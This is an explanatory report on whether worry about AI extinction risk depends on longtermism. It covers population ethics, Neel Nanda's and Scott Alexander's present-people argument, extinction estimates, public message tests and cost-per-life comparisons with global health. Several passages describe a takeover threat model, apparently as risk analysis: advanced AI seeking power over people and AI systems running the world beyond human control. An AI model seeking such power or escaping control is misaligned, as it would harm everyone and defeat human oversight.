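# The argument that concern about AI existential risk needs no longtermism

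## Longtermism and the other reasons to care about extinction

Many people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) believe that advanced AI could kill everyone on Earth within the lifetimes of people already born. For years, the best-known moral case for acting on that belief was that extinction would prevent the existence of the enormous number of people who might otherwise live in the future. In early 2022, two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI safety researcher Neel Nanda's *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022) and widely read blogger Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), argued that AI deserves concern because of what it threatens to do to people now alive, whatever one thinks about future generations. This report calls that the present-people argument.

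The argument that concern about AI existential risk needs no longtermism can refer to three separate claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. The most modest claim is that the risk to living people justifies concern about AI. A much bolder claim is that this risk justifies putting AI ahead of malaria, factory farming and every other cause. The third claim is about persuasion: that talking about living people is the better way to introduce the subject. This could be true even if the bolder claim is false.

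### The vocabulary

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out which uses of their money and working time do the most good, and then act on the answer. The journalist Matthew Yglesias recounts in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022) that it began by urging people to give more to charity and to compare what charities achieve for the money. Its people and institutions later took up other work, including preventing human extinction.

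An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The loss of potential includes outcomes in which people survive, such as a world dictatorship with surveillance so thorough that nobody can ever overthrow it. People often say "existential" when they just mean "extinction", and Nanda and Alexander mostly do too. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. A nuclear war that killed five billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. Nanda isn't much concerned with the distinction, since the collapse of civilisation "seems super bad" either way, but grants that it matters a lot to a longtermist.

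William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, gave his preferred definitions of longtermism in a comment under Alexander's post. Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations' interests should be "a key moral priority of our time", and strong longtermism is the view that it should be *the* key moral priority. Alexander had quoted a spring 2020 formulation of MacAskill's that was close to the strong version. MacAskill replied that he had since separated the two, and that he preferred to promote the weaker claim because he was more confident of it. He thought this made little practical difference, since strong longtermism recommends the same actions most of the time.

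The word "longtermism" also misleads people about timing. Eli Lifland (2022) points out in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* that longtermists care about the long-run effects of events that may come soon, although the word suggests plans to influence events a century away. An AI takeover in ten or twenty years, for example, would have permanent consequences. So a longtermist can think that the emergency is now, and "AI is coming soon" is no objection to longtermism.

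### What extinction costs beyond the deaths

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between the two wars. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

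Some arithmetic illustrates his point. In a world of 8 billion people, a war that kills 99 per cent leaves 80 million survivors, which is plenty to start again with. Suppose they do, and 400 billion people live over the following ten thousand years. If the war instead kills everyone, deaths rise only from 7.92 billion to 8 billion, but those 400 billion people never exist. (Yglesias retells the story with 99.9 per cent dead and 70 million left, but that many survivors fits a 99 per cent war; at 99.9 per cent there would be about 8 million.)

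Whether their absence counts as a loss is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different people in them. On the total view, it does. Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) sketches this view as holding that creating a person who has fifty happy years is just as good as giving fifty more happy years to someone who already exists. If we crudely count each early death and each missing life as one unit, the 99 per cent war means a loss of 7.92 billion units and the total war 408 billion, so extinction is about fifty times worse. The ratio depends on the guess about the future population, and longtermists often guess far higher than 400 billion.

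On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, so creating happy new people adds little or no value. Nobody is deprived by never having existed, so the 400 billion no longer count in the comparison, and the total war is only about 1 per cent worse than the 99 per cent war. But it still kills 8 billion people, and those deaths are no less bad on a person-affecting view. Lewis, who used a population of 7.6 billion, wrote his post against the habit of saying that reducing existential risk matters only if the total view is true. Hilary Greaves (2016) had discussed related questions earlier in *Extinction risk and population ethics*, a talk at Cambridge. She considered the total view and person-affecting views alongside averagism, which ranks populations by average well-being, and sided with what she called the "serious" view of extinction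 over the "dismissive" one.

Holding a person-affecting view does not by itself determine whether someone will want to reduce existential risk. One reader of Lewis's post remarked that most defenders of such views hold an asymmetric form, in which future bad lives count against an outcome but future good lives do not count for it. Anyone who applies that consistently, and adds up across all of time, gives nearly all the weight to preventing future suffering, which extinction would also prevent. The reader concluded that a committed holder of the asymmetric view should probably want existential risk to go up, unless humanity's survival would somehow reduce the suffering of other creatures. The present-people argument therefore works best for those whose view is symmetric, or who don't carry the asymmetry that far.

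### Three ways of not being a longtermist

People can mean different things when they reject longtermism, and the differences become clear once the catastrophe is assumed to be a few decades away.

If only people now alive matter, extinction matters less the later it happens, because each year some of them die of other causes and newborns don't count. Lewis notes that on this view, the same reduction in risk for the same money is worth less in ten years than it is today. Extinction a century from now would hardly matter, since almost nobody now living would still be alive.

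Others hold a wider person-affecting view, which also counts future people who will exist whatever we choose. Lewis gives the example of a bomb on a thousand-year timer. Planting it does its victims terrible harm, even though none of them is alive at the time. The wider view therefore counts everyone who would die in an extinction a century from now, and leaves out only the people who would have been born afterwards. Another reader pointed out to Lewis a well-known difficulty with this view. Small changes in what people do alter who meets whom and when, and therefore which children they conceive, so within a few generations hardly any particular person will exist regardless of our choices. The view has to count something looser, such as however many people there turn out to be, and Lewis agreed that this is hard to do.

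Authors use "person-affecting" for both the narrow and the wide position. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) uses it for the narrow one, a perspective that considers the interests of existing people, and contrasts it with an "impersonal" perspective that includes every possible future generation. Conclusions drawn from the narrow position do not necessarily apply to the wide one.

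Common-sense morality is ordinary moral belief rather than a theory of population. It includes special duties to family, limits on imposing risk on others, and some concern for descendants. Nanda's outlook is similar, putting people alive today somewhat ahead of people in the near future and well ahead of people in the distant future. A reader commenting on Lifland's post argued that putting existential risk first probably does depend on caring a fair amount about future people, but not on anything like strong longtermism, since common-sense ethics already includes concern for future generations and already suggests doing far more than we do. Alexander wrote in the same thread that what longtermism he had came down to a feeling that the end of the human race would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

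This makes common-sense morality a poor test of the present-people argument. Someone with ordinary views who agrees that the danger from AI matters enormously may be moved partly by the thought of their grandchildren, or of there being no more people. They are not a longtermist, but their agreement doesn't show that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify that concern.

The reasons to care about extinction extend beyond its effects on present and future people. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, lists five moral foundations for this concern: the future that humanity would lose, the people alive today who would die, the past generations whose shared project would end, the civilizational virtues, such as prudence, that humanity would turn out to lack, and the cosmic significance of what may be the universe's only rational beings. *Existential risk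 as common cause* (2018) argues that even someone who believes only art makes life worth living should worry about extinction, because no one would be left to enjoy art.

### Why the question came up

Between about 2020 and 2022, introductions to effective altruism often began with future generations. Alexander wrote that the word "long-termism" was taking over the movement's branding, citing the Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund's talk of "humanity's long-term prospects", and the coming launch of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Nanda complained that introductory courses taught newcomers strong longtermism, the equal value of future and present people, and the astronomical waste argument (roughly, that the universe could hold so many future lives that losing them would dwarf any present loss) before explaining why AI might be dangerous.

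Critics outside the movement naturally concluded that the work's purpose was to serve longtermism. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, attacked longtermism in 2021 essays in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*. Torres argued that longtermists count the loss of humanity's "potential" as a harm beyond the suffering and deaths, and that this makes them callous about any disaster that humanity would survive, especially climate change. Torres saw the study of existential risk as an outgrowth of the ideology that shares its faults. The evidence included Bostrom's description of a survivable disaster as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". The line is ugly, but Torres left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both kinds of catastrophe as unimaginably bad.

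Torres advised anyone who values humanity's survival to "care about the long term but reject the ideology of longtermism", in a passage shared in the 2023 MetaFilter thread *Is our future to be decided by the people most isolated from reality?* Someone who took that advice would have no reason to ignore a technology that might kill everybody. Nanda seems to have recognised that people who reject longtermism could still be persuaded to worry about AI risk. In a comment on the forum post *We should say more than x-risk is high*, he called longtermism bad marketing and needlessly exclusionary, because it is a niche philosophical position with some unsavoury conclusions. He added that the movement already had a serious image problem among people who ought to be its allies, and gave as an example the Twitter feed of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the present harms of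 AI.

### The debate from 2018 to 2026

Lewis's post of April 2018 estimated what reducing existential risk is worth on a person-affecting view. As far as he knew, nobody had done this before, though readers soon told him of a few rough earlier attempts. He concluded that reducing the risk is a good use of money but probably not the best one. In October 2021 Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a different measure in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. He started from the value of a statistical life, the sum that governments count as the benefit of preventing one expected death, and argued that by this standard the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes.

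Nanda's post came next. The version on Nanda's blog appeared on 11 February 2022, though people often date the post to 2021. The 2022 date fits the post's mention of two years of disruption from COVID. One reader of Nanda's forum copy saw it as building on Shulman's interview. Alexander's post followed in April, and in July an anonymous forum post, *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, made the case from concern for oneself and one's family.

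Lifland pushed back on 14 August 2022. He suspected it was too convenient that the same work came out on top whether or not future people count, and he compared rough cost estimates for several causes. He found that without future people, the priority of existential risk depends on disputable claims about how much animals matter and about tractability, meaning how much a given amount of money or work reduces a risk. Yglesias replied within about a week, as the blogger Matt Ball linked to his article in *More Longtermism* on 22 August 2022. Yglesias saw the dispute as one about facts. He wrote that if a researcher discovered a malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within the lifespan of people now living, it would be more important to convince others that the parasite was real than to address their general worldview.

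Shulman later developed his argument with the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Their 2023 paper, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argues that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. It also argues that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the best-known longtermist argument, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation as well. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute reissued the paper as a working paper in 2024, before its publication in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*.

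In a 2026 paper, Bostrom argues that people now alive could have reason to accept a considerable risk of extinction to get superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, soon, because it might cure ageing. Few of the earlier authors had considered that concern for living people could lead to this conclusion. Jack Clark had reported the argument by 16 February in *Import AI 445* (2026), an issue of his newsletter on AI research.

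## The argument of Nanda and Alexander, premise by premise

Nanda works full time on AI safety but is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, the moral theory that people often assume lies behind such work. It tells us to maximise the sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. He also has some sympathy for person-affecting views, but he thinks his doubts about total utilitarianism make almost no difference to what he should do. He argues from two factual claims, that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that engineered disease has at least a 0.1 per cent chance. He thinks these are enough to support the main practical conclusions of effective altruism, by which he mostly means that people should consider spending their careers on these two risks.

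Nanda doesn't derive the thresholds from a calculation, and seems to have picked minimums he could defend. His own estimate for AI is "probably 10-20%", with high uncertainty. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1 per cent chance to 8 million.

Nanda's case for the AI figure starts with the human brain. Evolution produced general intelligence despite tight limits on energy and on the size of a baby's head, so engineers can plausibly produce it too, and they need not stop at the human level. Gorillas survive mainly because humans want them to, and humans might end up in the same position with AI. The danger is greatest with systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans, and understand what power over people would let them do, because such systems might have an incentive to seek that power. Nanda thinks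 today's methods may well scale to human-level AI. If they don't, there is still time for another paradigm within his lifetime, since the field is under 70 years old and its paradigms last 10 to 30 years.

Nanda also doesn't ask anyone to maximise expected value, that is, to weight every outcome by its probability and pick the action with the best total. People who reject that rule still want bridges and planes to fail far less than 0.1 per cent of the time. This seems right, but the comparison supports some conclusions better than others. An engineer who approves a bridge with a 1 per cent chance of collapse has done something wrong, but it doesn't follow that a nurse should give up nursing to inspect bridges.

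He concedes a good deal. He calls the two claims "really weird beliefs" and says newcomers should be sceptical, though he thinks it unreasonable to dismiss them without a few hours of reading. He says that killing literally everyone is a very high bar, since it includes Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines, but he finds it easier to see how AI could do it than how a disease could. He accepts that all the effort may prove unnecessary. He also calls it justifiable to agree with him about AI and still think that climate change, global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem. One reader of the forum copy replied that this last point was more than a caveat, because if longtermism is what puts AI ahead of those causes, it affects what people do.

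### Alexander's version

Alexander makes the same argument. He writes that if you are under about 50, unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) might kill "you and everyone you know". He sees no need to first convince people that their descendants in the year 30,000 matter as much as they themselves do.

Alexander also argues that, in practice, longtermism rarely leads to different conclusions from thoughtful concern for the near term. A longtermist might fund efforts to raise economic growth by 0.01 per cent a year, which compounds over centuries, or to shift society's values slowly. But he seldom sees longtermists do this unless the work also has quicker effects. Most of them expect AI to end or transform civilisation within a hundred years, so they focus on the same period as everybody else.

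He has to invent a case to get a clear disagreement between longtermists and people who count only those alive at the time. Suppose you can either save 1 billion people from poverty for certain or have a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is 10 per cent as bad as death, ending the poverty is as good as preventing 100 million deaths. The 1 per cent chance also prevents 100 million deaths in expectation, so someone who counts only people alive at the time would be indifferent between the two. A longtermist also counts everyone who would have been born later, and so strongly prefers to try to prevent the war.

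Alexander calls the certainty a "hack" that he needed to make the arithmetic work, since nobody is ever offered the rescue of a billion people with no risk of failure. But the two people in the example would disagree across a wide range of odds. If the war would also prevent 400 billion future lives, and we crudely count each of them like a death, the longtermist prefers to prevent the war whenever the chance of success is above about 0.024 per cent, while the other person does so only above 1 per cent. Alexander's defence has to be that real opportunities seldom fall between these two thresholds, and he does argue, with a rough calculation of what money can achieve, that work on existential risk meets the higher one.

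### The premises

Nanda and Alexander together argue roughly as follows:

1. There is a real chance, of at least about 1 per cent, that advanced AI will kill everyone.
2. This could happen while most people now alive are still living.
3. The deaths of everyone alive would be so bad that a chance of this size calls for serious effort to prevent it, whatever one thinks about people who don't yet exist.
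4. There are things people can do to make it less likely.

Therefore AI deserves serious concern for the sake of people now alive.

Hardly anyone disputes how bad the deaths would be. Yglesias observes that an AI takeover within the lifetime of a new roof would matter to people devoted to their town, the arts or fish, and to people who care only about their own family.

Nanda and Alexander both say least about the premise that people can do something about the risk. In the discussion under his post, Nanda said that a 1 per cent chance of extinction, from a problem that fewer than 500 people were working on, felt "totally sufficient" to him. A reader replied that besides an important problem, you need a reasonably good plan for making it smaller. Some people in the field doubt that most alignment research (research on getting AI to pursue the goals we intend) lowers the risk at all, and many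 think careless work could raise it. When few people work on a problem, an extra person is more likely to find something useful to do, but we would also see few people working on it if nobody knew how to help.

What people can do also depends on who they are. Yglesias, replying to Lifland, calls the whole idea of prioritising "a little bit fake". He says he does almost everything he can about AI risk, but that amounts to an occasional column, because he has few specific policies to recommend and repeating himself wouldn't help. He also gives 10 per cent of his subscription revenue to global health. He accepts, or at least takes seriously, all four premises, but they change little about how he spends his time.

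### Oneself, one's family and everyone else

Alexander's phrase "you and everyone you know" appeals to both self-interest and love, and the argument as a whole also appeals to concern for billions of strangers. These three motives justify very different amounts of effort.

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* makes the personal appeal with numbers. Its anonymous author, a 23-year-old man in Britain, took the probability that human-level AI arrives in each year from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He multiplied it by 7.9 per cent, his estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe once such AI exists, which he drew from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. This gave him a 3.7 per cent chance of dying from AI within 30 years. British actuarial tables gave him a 5.3 per cent chance of dying from anything else. So if he died in that period, there was a 41 per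 cent chance that AI would be the cause, higher than for any other single cause.

One reader pointed out that Carlsmith's figure covers humanity losing control of its future, which need not kill anyone. Another noted that if the AI estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the 41 per cent could be anything from about 6 to 87 per cent. The author warned that the estimates were probably too high, because the people who make them already take the risk seriously. He later admitted that he had wrongly ignored pandemics and nuclear war, and said in a comment that he was trying to drive the point home, not to give a logical argument for it.

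He also denied that the numbers justify working on AI for purely selfish reasons, because one person can do so little about the risk. Lifland went further, arguing that someone who cared only about themselves, their family or a small community would very likely do better to enjoy the time they have, which is unlikely to mean "hunkering down and solving AI alignment".

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that one person's career cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. For a 23-year-old with 60 years left, that is worth at most about half an hour of extra life, and for a family of five it is worth a few hours. Across 8 billion people, it saves 8,000 lives on average, which would be a magnificent achievement. Nearly all of the case for such a career therefore rests on the value of strangers' lives, and the appeal to one's own life and family mainly makes the danger vivid. Self-interest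 can still justify actions that take less effort, such as voting for a government that takes the risk seriously.

Lifland also suspects that the position is unstable. If you don't care about future people, he asks, why care equally about people who are far away? One answer is that distant people exist and can be deprived of something, which is what matters on a person-affecting view. But anyone who gives this answer is doing population ethics, which Nanda and Alexander hoped to avoid.

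### How likely, and how soon

Alexander took his dates from Cotra, whose 2020 report gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. These estimates cover only the technology's arrival, so the argument also needs an estimate of the chance that its arrival goes badly. Using Carlsmith's figure of 7.9 per cent gives about a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2052, well above Nanda's minimum. By the time Yglesias wrote in August 2022, Cotra had moved her median date from 2052 to 2040.

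In late 2026, some of the people closest to the technology give higher figures over much shorter periods. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). At the same event Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to control it. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that he said on a podcast days later that the risk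 over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, with perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time.

Christiano's estimates are for takeover, by which he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but he would count it as a takeover even if nobody did. So his estimates don't apply directly to Nanda's premise, which is about extinction. In the same lectures he also made the personal version of the argument, telling the audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident", as Gibbs reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026). Christiano's claim covers death at any age, whereas the anonymous author had needed to restrict his to dying young.

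Other estimates are lower. MacAskill has put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 3 per cent, and Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has put the chance that AI destroys the world at 7 per cent. More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). This shows that the worry has spread well beyond safety campaigners, but a researcher could favour slowing or stopping development without thinking extinction likely.

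Some critics reject the probability estimates altogether. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance of this happening within a decade was above 10 per cent. The journalist Amanda Shendruk replied in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that no data support such a figure and that it lends false authority to a wild claim. She is right that nobody can derive the figure from past cases. One of Alexander's readers, who took the risk seriously, had already conceded that the published arguments for a high probability were "brittle". He said his own estimate was closer to a feeling acquired over years of work, and he thought the best he could offer an outsider was testimony.

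But the premise requires only that the chance not be well below 1 per cent, rather than that it be as high as 10. A lack of data doesn't justify confidence that the chance is well below 1 per cent either. An outsider in 2026 has to decide how far to trust people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten or more but are mostly above Nanda's threshold.

If the risk were below this floor, the argument would weaken quickly. Another of Alexander's readers explains this to newcomers by converting the risk of extinction over a century into expected deaths per year. A 10 per cent risk means about 7 million a year, 17 times as many as malaria causes. A 1 per cent risk means 700,000, still comparable with malaria. A 0.1 per cent risk means 70,000, a real problem but one that deserves fewer resources. If we add 400 billion future lives, even the 0.1 per cent risk means about 4 million expected lives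 lost a year. This is why the reader who complained of brittle arguments saw an advantage in longtermism, which would still make AI one of the most important problems at one chance in a thousand. Holden Karnofsky takes a similar position in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* (2022). He thinks AI would be worth working on even with modest estimates of how many people it affects, because the risk is so large and neglected, but he is less convinced about working on very small risks.

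Longtermism alone doesn't justify acting on every small probability, though. Some philosophers hold that we should ignore tiny chances, since otherwise a stranger could get our money by promising a large enough reward. In an April 2022 interview with the newsletter *Future Matters*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen mentioned that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in ten thousand, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day. A risk of one in a thousand is above that threshold. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is one in a million would have to reject Buffon's threshold as well as accept longtermism to justify acting on it.

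### Which argument persuades people

In a comment under Alexander's post, MacAskill doubted that Alexander could know which message works. He argued that this depends heavily on the audience, and that people steeped in a subject are bad at imagining how it sounds to a newcomer. He cited message tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which educated members of the public reacted about equally well to longtermism and to existential risk. Of the three most successful messages, one was about preparing for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, one was about the odds that your children or grandchildren will face some disaster, and one was about a good future for our children's children and their children. When the researchers asked how much governments should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last, though MacAskill didn't think this result was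 very informative. He added that many people hate the idea of AI risk and associate it with tech bros or doomsday cults.

Another commenter pointed out that two of the three winning messages are mostly about risk. Those two messages are also mostly about children and grandchildren, so they draw on common-sense morality more than on either of the rival pitches.

Nanda granted that it is probably harder to persuade people of AI risk than of longtermism. But he argued that anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI eventually, so starting with longtermism only gives them one more claim to accept. He also thought that very few people accept those arguments and then decline to help because they don't care about future generations. In the discussion of his post, he said that newcomers will accept only so many strange ideas, so the claim about AI should come first.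 A reader objected that the case for longtermism takes a few sentences, while Nanda's minimal case for AI risk runs to more than a page. By the end, Nanda said he would be happy for courses to keep some longtermism, provided it came after the risks and nobody made it a condition of caring about them.

MacAskill also worried about recruiting people with an argument that isn't your real reason for concern. People who are told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals. Similarly, people who join because AI might soon kill them could drift away if progress slowed, or take up the opposite cause once they heard how AI might benefit them.

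In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, which reports three pilot studies. In one, about 1,200 British adults read short descriptions of several ideas and causes and rated each on a seven-point scale from strong dislike to strong liking. AI safety scored 6.00 on average, reducing global catastrophic risk 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. The researchers estimated that 78 per cent of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Longtermism also came last when the researchers asked which topic people wanted to learn more about.

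In another study, about 2,100 American adults saw either only the names of various ideas, only descriptions, or both. Longtermism did badly in every group, even though the description used MacAskill's weaker version of the view. That counts against his hunch that weak longtermism is, if anything, the more appealing message. But the description placed the effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", and a version about grandchildren might have done better. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was among the better-liked names. It also suits the present-people argument better than "existential risk", which is defined by humanity's long-term potential, as *Future Matters* had objected to Alexander.

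These results favour Nanda, but they don't test his pitch, because people can like the reassuring phrase "AI safety" without believing that AI may kill them. The remaining study, of about 1,400 American adults, came closer to testing it. Some respondents read that a movement wanted to make advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while others read that it wanted to prevent threats that could cause human extinction. Across the eight causes tested, the more alarming or radical wording was generally less popular, although it made no difference for pandemics and climate change. Rethink Priorities also warned that the studies were pilots, and that people might respond differently if asked to join a movement. MacAskill was at least right about guesswork. Users of a forecasting site bet on six of the results and got four wrong, including whether the British public would prefer AI safety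 to effective giving.

The public has since heard much more about the danger. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll, taken after warnings from people in the industry, in which about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. If so, Nanda's strange idea now takes up less of a newcomer's tolerance for strangeness than it did in 2022.

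## Does the risk to living people make AI the top priority?

A 1 per cent chance that everyone dies is worth worrying about even if nobody yet knows what to do about it. Whether the next dollar should go towards reducing it is a different question, because the same dollar could buy mosquito nets. To compare the two, we need to know how much risk a dollar removes. If only people now alive count, and extinction would kill all of them, then:

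cost per life saved = money spent ÷ (people alive × absolute reduction in risk)

A 1 per cent reduction in risk can be relative or absolute. If the risk is 10 per cent, a relative reduction of 1 per cent leaves 9.9 per cent, while an absolute reduction of 1 percentage point leaves 9 per cent and would save ten times as many lives. Authors often write "reduce the risk by 1 per cent" without making clear which they mean.

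The usual benchmark comes from GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good for the money. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, between February 2025 and January 2026 it directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save about 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life. The $427 million includes grants with other aims, whose effects GiveWell left out of the count of lives, so the grants meant mainly to prevent deaths must cost less per life saved. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. To match that in a world of 8 billion people, $1 billion spent on AI risk would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000.

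Some health programmes may be cheaper still. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, wanted $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030 and raised about $9 billion. Its chief executive has said that every missing $1.5 billion puts 1.1 million lives at stake, or about $1,400 per life. If that is right, the bar for spending on AI risk is almost four times higher.

### Rough estimates from 2018 to 2022

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing extinction risk. The average person alive in 2018 was 38 and could expect to reach 70.5, so if all 7.6 billion people died, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, which is one in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion in a year would cut that year's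 risk by a hundredth of its value, a reduction of one in a million. On those assumptions, $1 billion would save an expected 247,000 years of life, at about $4,000 for each year of life.

When Lewis let the inputs vary, though, the simulation gave a mean of $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. Cases where the money achieves very little pull the mean up. At 32.5 years per person, $9,200 per year is about $300,000 per life. By Lewis's comparison, that is better value than extra health spending in rich countries, but worse than the best global health charities.

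His readers had reached very different figures. One had earlier assumed a 10 per cent risk within fifty years and that an extra $1 billion would cut that risk by a hundredth, which gave $125 per life saved. Another had helped build a model in which 10,000 researchers cut the risk from 7 per cent to 6 over ten years. That came to about £2 per year of healthy life, which this second reader now thought was at least ten to a hundred times too low.

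Alexander wrote in 2022 that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which charities of the kind GiveWell recommends could save for $30 million. He thought $30 million spent on existential risk could probably buy a much better chance than that. Lifland was less sure, because at Alexander's price a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would cost $3 billion, and a fund proposed by the researcher Linch Zhang aimed to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for the same reduction. Alexander's price was only three times the top of that range, and Lifland thought guesses this rough could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

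Lifland then put together his own comparison, counting only people now alive:

| Use of the money | Cost per life, or equivalent | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 | What Zhang's proposed fund aimed to pay |
| AI | $375 | $3 billion cuts a 10 per cent risk by a hundredth |
| Animal welfare | $450 | A rough estimate that it does ten times as much good as global health |
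| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 | A published estimate that works out at $104,000, made about 100 times more optimistic |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion cuts a 40 per cent risk of 5 billion deaths by a hundredth |
| Global health, such as bednets | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate at the time |

The $375 for AI began with a guess by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk from AI by 1 per cent. Lifland had to decide how long the spending would last and what "1 per cent" meant. He chose 30 years, for a total of $3 billion, and took 1 per cent to mean a hundredth of the existing risk. He used Ord's figure of 10 per cent for that risk, so the reduction is 0.1 percentage points. That saves 8 million of 8 billion people, and $3 billion divided by 8 million is $375.

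This is about 800 times cheaper than Lewis's figure. Both men counted only living people, so the gap doesn't come from population ethics. Lewis assumed a tenth of the risk that Lifland did, and he assumed that cutting it by a hundredth would take $1 billion a year for a century, or $100 billion in all, while Lifland allowed $3 billion. Those two differences account for a factor of more than 300, and most of the rest comes from the way Lewis averaged his simulation. Lewis had expected that people who disagreed with his result by a factor of ten would mostly be disagreeing about the facts.

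### How far to trust the ranking

AI looks 12 times better than bednets in the table, but Lifland didn't conclude that it was the better option. He considered the estimates so fragile that he treated options within a factor of ten to a hundred of one another as roughly equal. Some of the people giving the money away were more sceptical. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought the 80,000 Hours guess was too optimistic about the projects available to fund, and that AI might not beat bednets unless future people were counted. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder, said that being 4 to 20 times better without counting future people didn't seem to make the case for AI clear-cut.

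As one reader told Lifland, the range for existential risk in general reflects what somebody proposed paying, and a willingness to pay $1 billion for a 0.01-point reduction doesn't mean that anyone can deliver one at that price. Zhang agreed that the proposal assumed longtermist money would go to longtermist work. He added that many of his numbers came from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking and a few more days of less clear thinking, whereas GiveWell's were based on years of work.

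Even GiveWell doesn't choose programmes on such estimates alone. GiveWell (2017, updated April 2025) warns that charities frequently cite misleading and overly optimistic figures. When the estimates are rough guesses, an option may also rank first partly because its errors happened to favour it. Lifland's table shows how easily this can happen. He made the published pandemic figure about a hundred times more optimistic, but made the same figure only ten times more optimistic when he used it for nuclear war. Had he adjusted the nuclear war figure by the same factor as the pandemic figure, nuclear war would have come out at $125 per life and beaten AI.

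Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought Lifland had missed a more important point, that extra spending does less good as the total grows. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective, but he expected the world to spend at least tens of billions over the following decades, by which point an extra dollar might do 10 to 100 times less good. Applying that to Lifland's figure of $375 per life raises it to between $3,750 and $37,500, which makes bednets competitive or clearly better.

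Todd's best guess was that returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending buys the same reduction in risk. If a field spends ten times as much, its next dollar reduces risk by a tenth as much. Lifland replied that AI safety might never have had any easy wins, and that it was unclear whether most past work had helped at all. But if Todd is right, AI safety could have been the best use of money for living people when hardly anyone funded it, and could stop being the best as donors arrive. MacAskill had this in mind when he commented on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that any agreement between longtermists and others about what to do was "very fragile" and could easily change with more money and attention. The 80,000 Hours guess was already several years old in 2022, so it is now out of date.

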